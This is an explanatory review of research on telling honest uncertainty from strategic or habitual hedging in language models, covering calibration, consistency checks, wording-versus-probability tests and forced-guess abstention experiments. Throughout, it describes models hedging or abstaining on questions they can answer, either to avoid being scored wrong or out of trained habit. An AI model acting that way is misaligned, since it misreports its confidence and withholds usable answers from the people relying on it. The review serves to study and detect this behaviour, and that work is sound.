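# Telling honest uncertainty apart from strategic hedging in language model outputs

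## What a hedge can mean, and why labels are missing

A hedge is a reply that weakens or withholds commitment to an answer, such as "probably" or "I don't know". The idea comes from linguistics, where hedges let speakers show how committed they are to a statement (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*). Language models also hedge, and people tend to read their hedges as reports of doubt. That reading can be wrong, because the same words can come from a model that lacks the answer or from one that has an answer but scores better by not committing to it. These cases are hardest to tell apart when nobody can look up the correct answer.

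Suppose an engineer asks a coding assistant whether a planned database change will lose any records, and the assistant replies that it is hard to say. There are at least three possible explanations for this reply.

The model may hedge because nothing in its training or in the conversation settles the matter. This is honest uncertainty, because more information changes the hedge. If the engineer pastes in the full script and the list of affected tables, the model stops hedging.

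The model may instead have a usable answer but hedge because of what hedging gains or avoids, which is called strategic hedging. A plain "no" can turn out wrong and get a bad rating, while "hard to say" is almost impossible to prove wrong. More information doesn't remove this kind of hedging, but different incentives do, such as a grading rule that treats vague replies as failures.

The hedge may also be a habit. If training contained many cautious replies to questions like "will this break anything?", that wording can trigger caution whether or not the model has an answer, and whether or not caution is rewarded. Habitual hedging changes when the question is reworded, so the same assistant lists the records the script deletes when asked to list them. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that models learn to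 imitate the surface of abstention, the strongest form of hedge, in which the model refuses outright to answer.

None of the three explanations requires a view about conscious intent. "Strategic" means that the hedge depends on the payoff, and an observer can test that by changing the payoff and seeing whether the hedge changes. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish a mentalist reading of degrees of belief, as real mental states that help cause behaviour, from a behaviourist reading, in which an observer derives them from a pattern of choices. They find the evidence for such mental states in language models inconclusive, but the three explanations need only the behaviourist reading.

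### Where a model's confidence comes from

Given a text, a language model computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers on different tries. Keeling and Street give the example of asking who directed *Fight Club*. If 95 of 100 tries return David Fincher, an observer might put the model's confidence near 95%.

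They also warn that these shares depend on settings the user chooses. One such setting, the temperature, makes the shares more uneven when lowered and more even when raised. A model that gives two candidate answers 73% and 27% at temperature 1 gives them 98% and 2% at temperature 0.25, although what it has learned hasn't changed.

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches its accuracy, so that claims given 70% confidence are true 70% of the time. But a model can be perfectly calibrated without helping readers tell true claims from false ones, for example by giving 50% to every claim in a set where half are true.

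Developers train a model in two stages. Pretraining fits it to a very large body of text and produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, partly through example dialogues and partly through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect calibration from pretraining, because if scaling a model's high probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, further training could easily make that improvement. The paper reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

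Post-training can also reward hedging. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, and Kalai and colleagues prove that under this rule "I don't know" never has a higher expected score than a guess. A grader that penalizes errors more than vagueness reverses the incentive. Kalai and colleagues propose stating in the question that the model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and that a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so a model that is 60% sure should abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points.

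That abstention is borderline, because the model would answer if it had more information or the penalty were smaller. It still counts as honest, since a 60% guess is not a usable answer at those stakes and the model conceals nothing if it gives "60%" when asked for a number. The hedge becomes strategic when the model's confidence is high enough to justify an answer but the reply expresses doubt anyway.

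A hedge tells a reader without this background little about whether an answer is right, judging by the figures in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026). Models hedged 11.1% of their right answers and only 24.7% of their wrong ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, 64.0% of the time compared with 40.2%. But when hedging was used to rank right answers above wrong ones, its AUROC was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

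Abstention also depends heavily on the model. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models questions on Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time. Differences in Arctic knowledge are unlikely to explain such a wide gap between models from the same company. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention in every model, as we would expect if the uncertainty were honest, but the increases were modest compared with the gaps between models, and only two remained significant after statistical correction. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that reported confidence may reflect a learned style of communication, which is consistent with these results.

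### Why nobody holds the correct answers

An overseer who had the correct answers, which researchers call labels, could find the questions a model gets right under pressure and see whether it hedges on them. That would at least rule out ignorance. Labels can be missing for several reasons, and *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes some of them. Chess engines outplay every human, so people can see who won a game but cannot grade the engine's evaluation of a single position. Forecasts can't be checked until the date they are about. Once a judge has jailed a suspect, nobody can observe whether that suspect would have reoffended on bail.

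Human ratings are a poor substitute for the missing labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that training on human ratings can reward errors the raters cannot detect. The ratings therefore get worse as the model comes to know more than its overseers, which is also when the answers it withholds would be most useful. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that without labels in deployment, failures "could happen silently".

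Overseers can still check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Nobody knows the true probability that Argentina will win a World Cup, but a model that puts it at 50% must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. This consistency check is label-free, meaning that it uses no correct answers from outside. Passing the check proves much less than failing it. Fluri and colleagues stress that a failure proves at least one of the answers wrong, though it doesn't show which.

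Developers have gone further and used consistency as a training signal. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches for logically consistent answers that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On average, an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained this way matched a counterpart trained on human labels.

Fluri and colleagues also suggest that consistency checks might expose dishonest answers, assuming that it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth. This is plausible for outright lies, because a liar has to keep a false story consistent, but hedging involves no such story.

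### The negation check

If a model separately gives a probability *p* for a claim and *q* for its negation, the two should add up to 1, so a natural penalty is the squared gap, (1 − *p* − *q*)². Burns and colleagues used this formula to train a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's activations (its internal numerical states), but it also applies to probabilities a model states in words.

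A model that believes a claim might assign a probability of 0.9 to the claim and 0.2 to its negation. These sum to 1.1, so the penalty is 0.01. A model that answers 0.5 and 0.5 to everything has a penalty of zero, even though its answers carry no information. Training that minimised this penalty would therefore not favour informative answers over uninformative ones.

A more refined score has the same flaw. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model, and they fail any pair of answers that yields 0.01 or more. Answering 0.9 to a question and 0.2 to its negation yields about 0.02, which fails, while answering 0.5 to both yields zero. Paleka and colleagues say that forecasting 50% on every question passes the negation check and two others. It actually satisfies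 seven of their ten conditions. This strategy breaks the three that involve multiplying probabilities or adding up separate cases: if A has probability 0.5, and B given A has probability 0.5, then "A and B" should get 0.25, but the strategy gives it 0.5.

They expect that passing many kinds of check at once is difficult without a consistent picture of the world. This is true for the flat forecaster, but not for one that treats every basic claim as an independent coin flip and calculates the other probabilities from there, giving 0.25 to "A and B" and 0.75 to "A or B". This second forecaster satisfies all ten conditions, yet its forecasts contain no information about any claim.

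The collapse also happens in practice. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained models against a trader of this kind. Inconsistency on negations fell a hundredfold, but half the runs collapsed into what the paper calls an "uninformative equilibrium". Adding a calibration term to the training objective fixed the collapse. In the accompanying theory, the pressure toward calibration comes from bets settled on claims with checkable answers, so the method still needs labels. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter model combined near-zero inconsistency with near-total confidence on most items, which is uninformative at the opposite extreme. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) gives a two-line proof of the general point that a model can earn the full reward for consistency by giving one fixed answer to every question. Its proposed remedy, rewarding consistency only when the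 answers are correct, also needs labels.

Burns and colleagues address this without labels by adding a second penalty, the square of the smaller of the two probabilities. The total penalty is now 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for the model that answers 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.25 for the one that answers 0.5 and 0.5. This works for their purpose, which is finding a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. It fails as a test of honesty because it penalizes all hedging, whether or not the hedge conceals an answer. A model with no information about whether the claim is true also gets a penalty of 0.25 for answering 0.5 and 0.5.

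### What "uncertain" refers to

Some of the confusion in this area arises because "the model is uncertain" can mean three things. It can refer to the output distribution, which is the probabilities over possible answers or the spread of answers over many samples. It can refer to the self-report, such as "I'm about 60% sure". It can also refer to the disposition to act, which shows in whether the model commits to an answer, bets on it or builds a plan on it.

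A model's stated confidence, its token probabilities and its decision to answer or abstain may not agree. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) obtains the self-report in a separate run, in which the model sees the question with its own earlier answer and judges that answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that calibrated token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, while stated confidence better predicted whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that raising the penalty for errors to as much as 100 points barely changed how often models abstained, even when their stated confidence made abstaining the better choice.

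The gap between models' stated beliefs and their behavior may be closing. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions in simplified medical diagnosis and found only small discrepancies in the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) asked about each case in sixteen ways, including bets, and used some of the replies to infer a single number for the model's degree of belief. That number predicted the remaining replies well for highly capable models, but much less reliably for weaker ones. Neither result concerns a model with something to gain from vagueness, but both make a mismatch in a strong model more informative, because general incoherence is a less likely explanation.

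Few experiments directly vary the payoff of a hedge. Most of the evidence comes from related behaviours such as abstention, lying and deliberate underperformance. The table's predictions assume that each hedge has a single cause, although a real hedge can have more than one. Strategic and habitual hedging look alike in many rows because in both the model may have an answer it does not give. They differ most clearly in the rows on payoffs and on the chance of being checked.

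| Test | Honest uncertainty | Strategic hedging | Habitual hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare wording with token probabilities | Both show doubt | Doubtful words, confident probabilities | Doubtful words at any probability |
| Force a guess and sample repeatedly | Answers scatter | Answers concentrate | Answers concentrate if the model knows |
| Change the elicitation format | Similar doubt in each format | Doubt wherever commitment is risky | Doubt comes and goes with the format |
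| Offer bets and payoffs | Choices fit the stated confidence | Hedging falls when it costs more | Little response |
| Shift internal confidence | Hedging follows | Hedging follows the payoff instead | Little response |
| Watch later reasoning and action | No reliance on one answer | Model uses the answer it withheld | Model may use it too |
| Supply decisive evidence | Hedge disappears | Hedge stays while it pays | Hedge stays while the wording does |
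| Read belief from activations | No clear answer | Clear answer | Clear answer if the model knows |
| Compare checkpoints before and after training | Hedges match gaps in the base model's knowledge | Hedging grows where training rewarded it | Hedging grows around trained wordings |
| Vary the chance of being checked | No change | Hedging changes with the chance | No change |

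## Comparing the wording with the model's own probabilities

The simplest test compares how certain an answer sounds with how certain the model appears to be, based on its own probabilities. If the answer sounds much less certain than the probabilities suggest, a lack of information probably doesn't explain the hedge. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, defined both measurements. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give to a claim after seeing only the model's reply. To estimate confidence, they ask the same question 20 more times and count the new answers that contradict the claim. Confidence is one minus that share. A second language model acts as judge for both. The difference between the two numbers is the faithfulness gap, and a reply's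 faithfulness is

1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|,

where the average runs over the claims in the reply.

Suppose a model says of Barack Obama, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure", and the judge rates the answer's decisiveness at 0.5. If 18 of the 20 new answers agree with 1961 and two name other years, confidence is 0.9. The gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0.4, so faithfulness is 0.6. If the same model had simply answered "1961", with a decisiveness of 1, the gap would be 0.1.

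The formula ignores the direction of the gap. A model that says "definitely 1961" when only 60% of its samples agree also has a gap of 0.4, but it is overclaiming. A low faithfulness score alone therefore doesn't suggest strategic hedging, which can only make the words weaker than the probabilities.

Yona and colleagues compare a model's wording with its confidence rather than with the truth. To explain why, they imagine a model trained on conspiracy channels that has become very confident of a falsehood. Hedging the falsehood heavily would make the model better calibrated, but would misrepresent its internal state.

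### How models word their answers

Yona and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models on questions about obscure films, books and people, and on real search queries. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, although their answers often varied between samples. When told to hedge if uncertain, they did, but their hedging had little relation to their confidence. They hedged some answers that they gave consistently and gave some inconsistent answers without a hedge. Strategic hedging would also produce hedges on consistent answers, but here hedging brought the models no benefit and the prompt had told them to hedge.

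Newer models also give most of their wrong answers without hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence*, two raters coded the wording of five open-weight models' answers to 142 factual questions. The models included Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. The raters found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers, which helps explain why hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

That figure is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. Hedges appear in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so only the wrong answer has a hedge in about 22% of pairs, and only the right one in about 8%. The other 70% are ties. Adding half the ties to the 22% gives 0.57, and the raters' finer three-level coding gives 0.56. Hedging predicts errors poorly mainly because most pairs are ties.

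Internal signals usually predict errors better than wording does. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) puts the AUROC of published confidence signals at 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models have information about their errors that their wording leaves out.

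*Wrong with Confidence* also asked each question with a key detail removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A model that answers the shorter question usually has to guess who the chief is. Yet the models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to the complete ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. One possible reason for the small difference is that the system prompt asked for concise answers, which may discourage hedging. The experiment also can't show which hedged answers the models were confident in, because the service that ran them returned no token probabilities.

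### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, in which case a tester could learn what the word means for that model. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence, again estimated from repeated samples, over the sentences containing that phrase. They then used the average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrase.

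The predictions worked fairly well within a dataset, with average errors between 0.08 and 0.16 depending on the model. Across datasets, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, which made the order of the phrases look more stable across datasets for most models. For Qwen3-32B, the rankings on different datasets had an average correlation of 0.88, which fell to 0.27 when the no-hedge category was removed. The correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39, while one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed no drop. For most models, then, the presence or absence of a hedge is the part of the signal that carries over between tasks.

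The average confidence behind a phrase also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. Habitual hedging would produce this pattern, because if a model adds "likely" regardless of how sure it is, the average confidence behind "likely" will match its average confidence on the dataset. The pattern could also appear if the model does use "likely" to express a level of confidence, but that level changes between datasets. In either case, a tester who finds that "likely" goes with a confidence of 0.9 on trivia can't assume the same for coding, and needs a baseline from the same kind of task.

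The decisiveness score is uncertain too. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that each hedge could express, and the average range for English was 23 percentage points wide. A smaller gap between the wording and the model's probability may reflect only the choice of reader. Automated judges add their own error. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *MetaFaith* that the original judging method correlated at only 0.21 with human ratings of hedged answers, compared with 0.67 for their replacement.

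### Self-reported scores and logits

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 base and instruction-tuned models on eight tasks with fixed answer options. Each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Across individual questions, the correlation between this rating and the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer averaged only 0.135. Hedges in ordinary prose may behave differently from these numerical ratings.

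The researchers also averaged both measures for each combination of model, task and prompt. The correlation between these averages was 0.26 for base models and almost exactly zero for tuned ones. Tuned models often had probabilities near 1 and self-ratings near the top of the scale, which left little variation to correlate. On individual questions, the correlation was 0.172 for tuned models and 0.118 for base models, which was not a significant difference, but the two measures were further apart in tuned models.

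Probabilities that crowd near 1 are a serious problem for the test. If a tuned model assigns a probability of 0.99 to nearly every option it chooses, a self-rating of 7 out of 10 leaves a gap of 0.29 whatever caused the rating, so almost any hedge will look like a hedge on a confident answer.

The gap between a model's wording and its probabilities also changes for reasons unrelated to the question. When Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the prompt, all three raised the models' self-ratings and weakened the link between those ratings and the logits. Telling the models to report their final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

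### Narrowing the gap

Developers can narrow the gap between a model's wording and its internal confidence by prompting or fine-tuning. Researchers usually report results as a score called cMFG, which Yona and colleagues introduced to compare models with different mixes of confident and unconfident answers. It sorts answers into ten bins by internal confidence, averages faithfulness within each bin and gives every bin equal weight. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, which they treat as the baseline. With ordinary prompts, the models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked for hedging, the best score was 0.70.

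MetaFaith is a way of writing system prompts that improve this score. The most effective version tells the model that it is highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. Liu and colleagues also tried prompts without the claim about sensitivity. The table gives cMFG on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works. Ranges show the results for prompts written by two models.

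| Model | Basic request to hedge | Hedging prompt without the sensitivity claim | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The gains are large, but at least half of each gain remains without the claim about sensitivity. The baseline is also a problem. A model that attaches the same "maybe", with a decisiveness of 0.5, to every answer would have a cMFG of about 0.75, although its wording carries no information about its confidence. The gap between its decisiveness and its confidence is close to 0.5 in the highest and lowest bins and close to zero in the middle ones, for an average of 0.25. No figure in the table is higher than 0.75. A prompt could therefore produce all of these improvements by making the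 model hedge more, without targeting the answers it is less confident in.

Liu and Cohan gave four models a MetaFaith-style prompt, and in all four the internal confidence behind different phrases became more similar. In Llama 3.1 8B, the relative spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13. The choice of phrase was therefore a weaker guide to the model's confidence, even though this kind of prompt raises faithfulness scores. Human judges preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the basic prompt 83% of the time, which shows that the wording is more useful to readers but not that it reflects the model's internal confidence.

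Fine-tuning gives better evidence of a link between a model's wording and its probabilities. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) introduced Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They sampled ten answers to each training question and measured confidence in each answer by how well it agreed with the others. They then added a hedge from a fixed table, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 or "certain" above 0.90, and trained the model on the results. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

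Tuning raised the cMFG of OLMo2 13B on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.78. Training used only PopQA questions, but the model also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other question sets. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points across the variants. The tuned model used phrases from the whole range, so constant hedging doesn't explain this result. Its hedging also varied between answers to the same question. In repeated samples, it said "very likely" when it named Woody Allen as the director of *Anything Else*, and "almost impossible" when it gave another name. This is some evidence against a shortcut that Yona, Geva and Matias warn about, in which a model learns to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare.

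Even so, the tuned model learned wording that matches the score better than it matches ordinary speech. The table pairs confidence of 0.1 or less with "impossible", and the model used that word for about a third of its PopQA answers. If ten samples name ten different directors, each name is a guess, but none is impossible. Someone with no idea would normally say "I'm guessing". Replacing the phrases with a different set gave a cMFG of 0.80.

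The gap between wording and probabilities can be small even when the model doesn't choose its own hedges. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a pipeline that also produces faithful wording, but does so by using a separate confidence estimate to adjust the hedging after the model has answered. The experiments with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning show that a model can learn to put its sampling variability into words, but they didn't test whether it would keep doing so when it could gain from being vague.

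### What a confident distribution behind a hedge shows

Suppose a model's answer includes "possibly", but 19 of 20 new samples give the same answer. Either strategic hedging or a habit would explain this. According to Yona, Geva and Matias, training can create such a habit if the examples give "I don't know" as the response to a question the model can answer correctly. The model then learns to express uncertainty it doesn't have.

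The probabilities may also be miscalibrated. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally made token probabilities and sampling agreement less calibrated but stated confidence more calibrated. In a tuned model, cautious wording may therefore be more accurate than confident probabilities. A model could also have learned that its first answers in some field are often wrong, in which case its hedge would be honest even though its samples agree.

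Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. Asked where Obama was born, a model may divide its probability between "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii". Neither answer then gets a high probability, even though both name the same state. Yona and colleagues avoid this by counting only contradictions between answers as uncertainty. Long answers can produce the opposite error, because predictable words raise the average token probability whether or not the claim is right. In Terranova and colleagues' comparison, token probabilities were the best-calibrated measure on multiple-choice questions. On free-form answers they did worse than the hedges, though both did poorly, with average errors of 0.54 and 0.49 respectively.

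Asking for a hedge may also change the probabilities. Terranova and colleagues found an average calibration error of 0.11 for answer options under a plain prompt and 0.28 when the model also had to express its confidence in words. But Zhang and colleagues found that asking for a numerical rating had little effect on the logits. It is safer to measure internal confidence in a separate run with no request for a hedge.

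Hedging despite high internal confidence is therefore a reason to investigate further. It is more suspicious if the same model, with similar internal confidence on the same kind of task, doesn't hedge when a mistake would have no consequences for the model.

The test also misses the strongest hedges, replies that give no answer. Yona and colleagues excluded these, which made up 1% of replies to the ordinary prompt and 10% when they asked the models to express uncertainty. If the coding assistant tells the engineer that the change will "probably not" lose records, a judge can score that claim and compare it with new samples. But "hard to say" contains no claim to score, so a tester first has to get the assistant to commit to an answer.

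## Forcing a guess and sampling the answer many times

A tester can get past "hard to say" by asking again without the option to abstain. The engineer might ask the coding assistant whether the database change will lose records and allow only "yes" or "no". One forced answer reveals little, because a model with no information also has to pick one. So the tester repeats the question, perhaps 20 times in fresh conversations, and counts how many times each answer comes up.

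Answer concentration is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Entropy summarises the whole spread:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of samples giving each answer. It is zero when all the samples agree and largest when they divide evenly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, rescale it to 1 − H/log *M*, where *M* is the number of options, so that 0 means an even spread and 1 means complete agreement. If 18 of the assistant's 20 answers are "no", the concentration is 0.9, the entropy is 0.33 (using natural logarithms) and the rescaled score is 0.53. If the answers split ten to ten, the concentration is 0.5 and the score is 0.

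Free-text answers need to be grouped by meaning before they can be counted. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use another language model to reduce each reply to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same.

If a model is honestly uncertain, its forced guesses should scatter across samples. If it has an answer but hedges, whether strategically or out of habit, its guesses should cluster on that answer. Clustering is therefore evidence against ignorance, but it doesn't show whether the hedging is strategic or habitual. Scattered guesses are weaker evidence for ignorance than clustered guesses are against it, because a model that gains from hiding what it knows could also guess at random when forced.

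### Adding and removing an "Unknown" option

Ling and colleagues used forced guesses to find out whether models abstain on questions they can answer. They gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each with a list of facts and a conclusion to judge true or false. Half came from FLD, a set of artificial proofs up to 20 steps long, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. The researchers then added "Unknown" as a third answer, although every problem had a definite solution.

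| Model | Problems | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

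Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. On four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, the same change lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. The models ran on a partner company's servers, where Ling and colleagues report that they performed very differently from the public versions, so the exact figures may not apply to the public versions.

Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". Abstention changed by at most 6.2 points. One model replied, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." They conclude that the extra option triggers the abstention whatever it is called. But they still asked the models whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined, and the unrelated word was the only label left for "undetermined". The experiment therefore shows that models can work out what an oddly named option is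 for, but not that an option with no meaning makes them abstain.

When the models were asked why they had chosen "Unknown", 94.6% to 100% of their explanations cited insufficient facts, and hardly any cited the models' own limited ability. The explanations citing insufficient facts were false, because the facts settled every problem. But "undetermined" in a logic exercise means that the facts are insufficient, so a model that looked for a proof, failed to find one and concluded that none existed could give the same explanation by honest mistake.

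Other results show that the abstentions weren't random. The models chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of undetermined problems and 34.5% of solvable ones. They abstained more on longer proofs, although abstention rates could exceed 20% even on proofs of one to three steps. When the researchers repeated each abstained problem three times, the models abstained every time on 66.1% of them. That rules out sampling noise, but a model would also abstain repeatedly on a problem that was too hard for it.

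### Looking for the answer behind the abstention

Ling and colleagues then returned to the problems the models had abstained on and required them to choose true or false. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The follow-up message also told them to pay more attention and overcome the limits of their ability, and said that the problem could be reasoned out, so some of the gain may come from a second, more careful attempt. In one FLD problem, GPT-5.4-nano abandoned the proof when "Unknown" was available and completed it when it wasn't. This suggests that the option reduced the model's effort, in which case it had no finished answer to conceal when it abstained.

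The models' written reasoning gives little evidence that they were concealing an answer either. A separate classifier labeled each reasoning trace with the conclusion it supported. Across all the solvable problems, adding "Unknown" raised the classifier's failure rate only from 34.4% to 37.0%, far less than the fall in accuracy. On the abstained problems, however, 40.6% of traces supported the right answer and 37.4% the wrong one. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that this split is statistically indistinguishable from an even one (*p* = 0.26) and base their argument on the forced answers instead.

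Ling and colleagues also looked for the layer where abstention arises in three versions of Olmo-3-7B. They used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. Adding "Unknown" as an answer option raised its probability mainly in the last eight of 33 layers. Its log-odds there rose by an average of 13.9 in the version tuned on example dialogues, 4.7 in the base model and 0.6 in a version that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They interpret this as late layers overriding a correct answer, but any model that follows instructions should give a word more probability once the prompt lists it as a valid answer. They also didn't look for the true/false answer in the middle layers, which would require reading the model's belief from its activations.

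Comparing base and tuned models gives better evidence of a trained habit. In the two smallest of four Gemma 4 models, tuning raised both accuracy and abstention. On FLD, each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention on solvable problems. In the two largest models, tuning still improved accuracy, but the gap in abstention nearly closed because larger tuned models abstained less and larger base models abstained more. Ling and colleagues suggest that training rewards abstention equally whether a problem is unanswerable or merely difficult, so models learn to choose "Unknown" whenever it is available and the reasoning is hard. The experiment did not vary what the models stood to gain from abstaining, so it is not evidence of strategic hedging.

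### Estimating how much the models knew

A score of 66% on true/false problems includes lucky guesses. To remove them, Ling and colleagues suppose that a model knows the answer to a share α of the abstained problems and flips a coin on the rest. Its forced accuracy *P* is then

*P* = α + (1 − α)/2, which gives α = 2*P* − 1.

A forced accuracy *P* of 0.661 gives a known share of about 32%. Across the six combinations of model and problem set, forced accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4%, so the known share ranged from 5% to 67%. Ling and colleagues call the 32% a strict lower bound on the share of abstentions that don't reflect ignorance.

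The formula 2*P* − 1 doesn't give a lower bound on how many answers the model knows if the model has partial information. Suppose it leans toward the right answer on every problem, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.66. Its forced accuracy is again 66% and the formula again gives 32%, although the model knows none of the answers. It could then honestly abstain on every problem if the scoring rule sets a 75% confidence threshold. The formula measures only the average advantage over chance, which could be concentrated in a few problems or spread over all of them.

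Firm but false answers bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If the model always gives the wrong answer on a share *w* of the problems, then 2*P* − 1 equals α − *w*, so the formula underestimates α, the true known share.

The pooled figure also hides a large difference between models. By Ling and colleagues' own formula, GPT-5.4-nano abstained on FLD about as often as an honest model would, although they present it as their clearest case against honest uncertainty. They base this on its abstaining on more problems (69.4%) than it had solved without the option to abstain (61.9%). But under their formula, 61.9% accuracy means that it knew about 24% of the answers and guessed the other 76%. When forced to answer the problems it had abstained on, it was right 52.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. This combination of model and dataset supplied about a third of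 all the abstentions in the study. The evidence that models abstained on problems they could have answered comes from the other combinations, where forced accuracy was higher.

Short-answer questions make lucky guesses much rarer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia and on questions about people and works of varying fame. Under a scoring rule that favoured answering only above 75% confidence, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 questions. When told never to abstain in a separate run, it answered 32% of those 483 correctly. In that run, the model didn't see its earlier abstention and wasn't urged to try harder, which avoids the main problem with the follow-up message that Ling and colleagues used.

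The 32% accuracy is again an average over questions the models were likely to get right and questions they were likely to get wrong, so it doesn't justify abstaining on all of them. Moon asked the models, in a fresh conversation, whether each of their forced answers was correct, and used labels to turn their replies into probabilities. If the models had answered only when that probability exceeded 50%, they would have answered 46% of the questions, with 71% accuracy. They therefore had information that distinguished their better answers from their worse ones, but they had abstained on nearly all the questions in both groups.

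### Using concentration instead of accuracy

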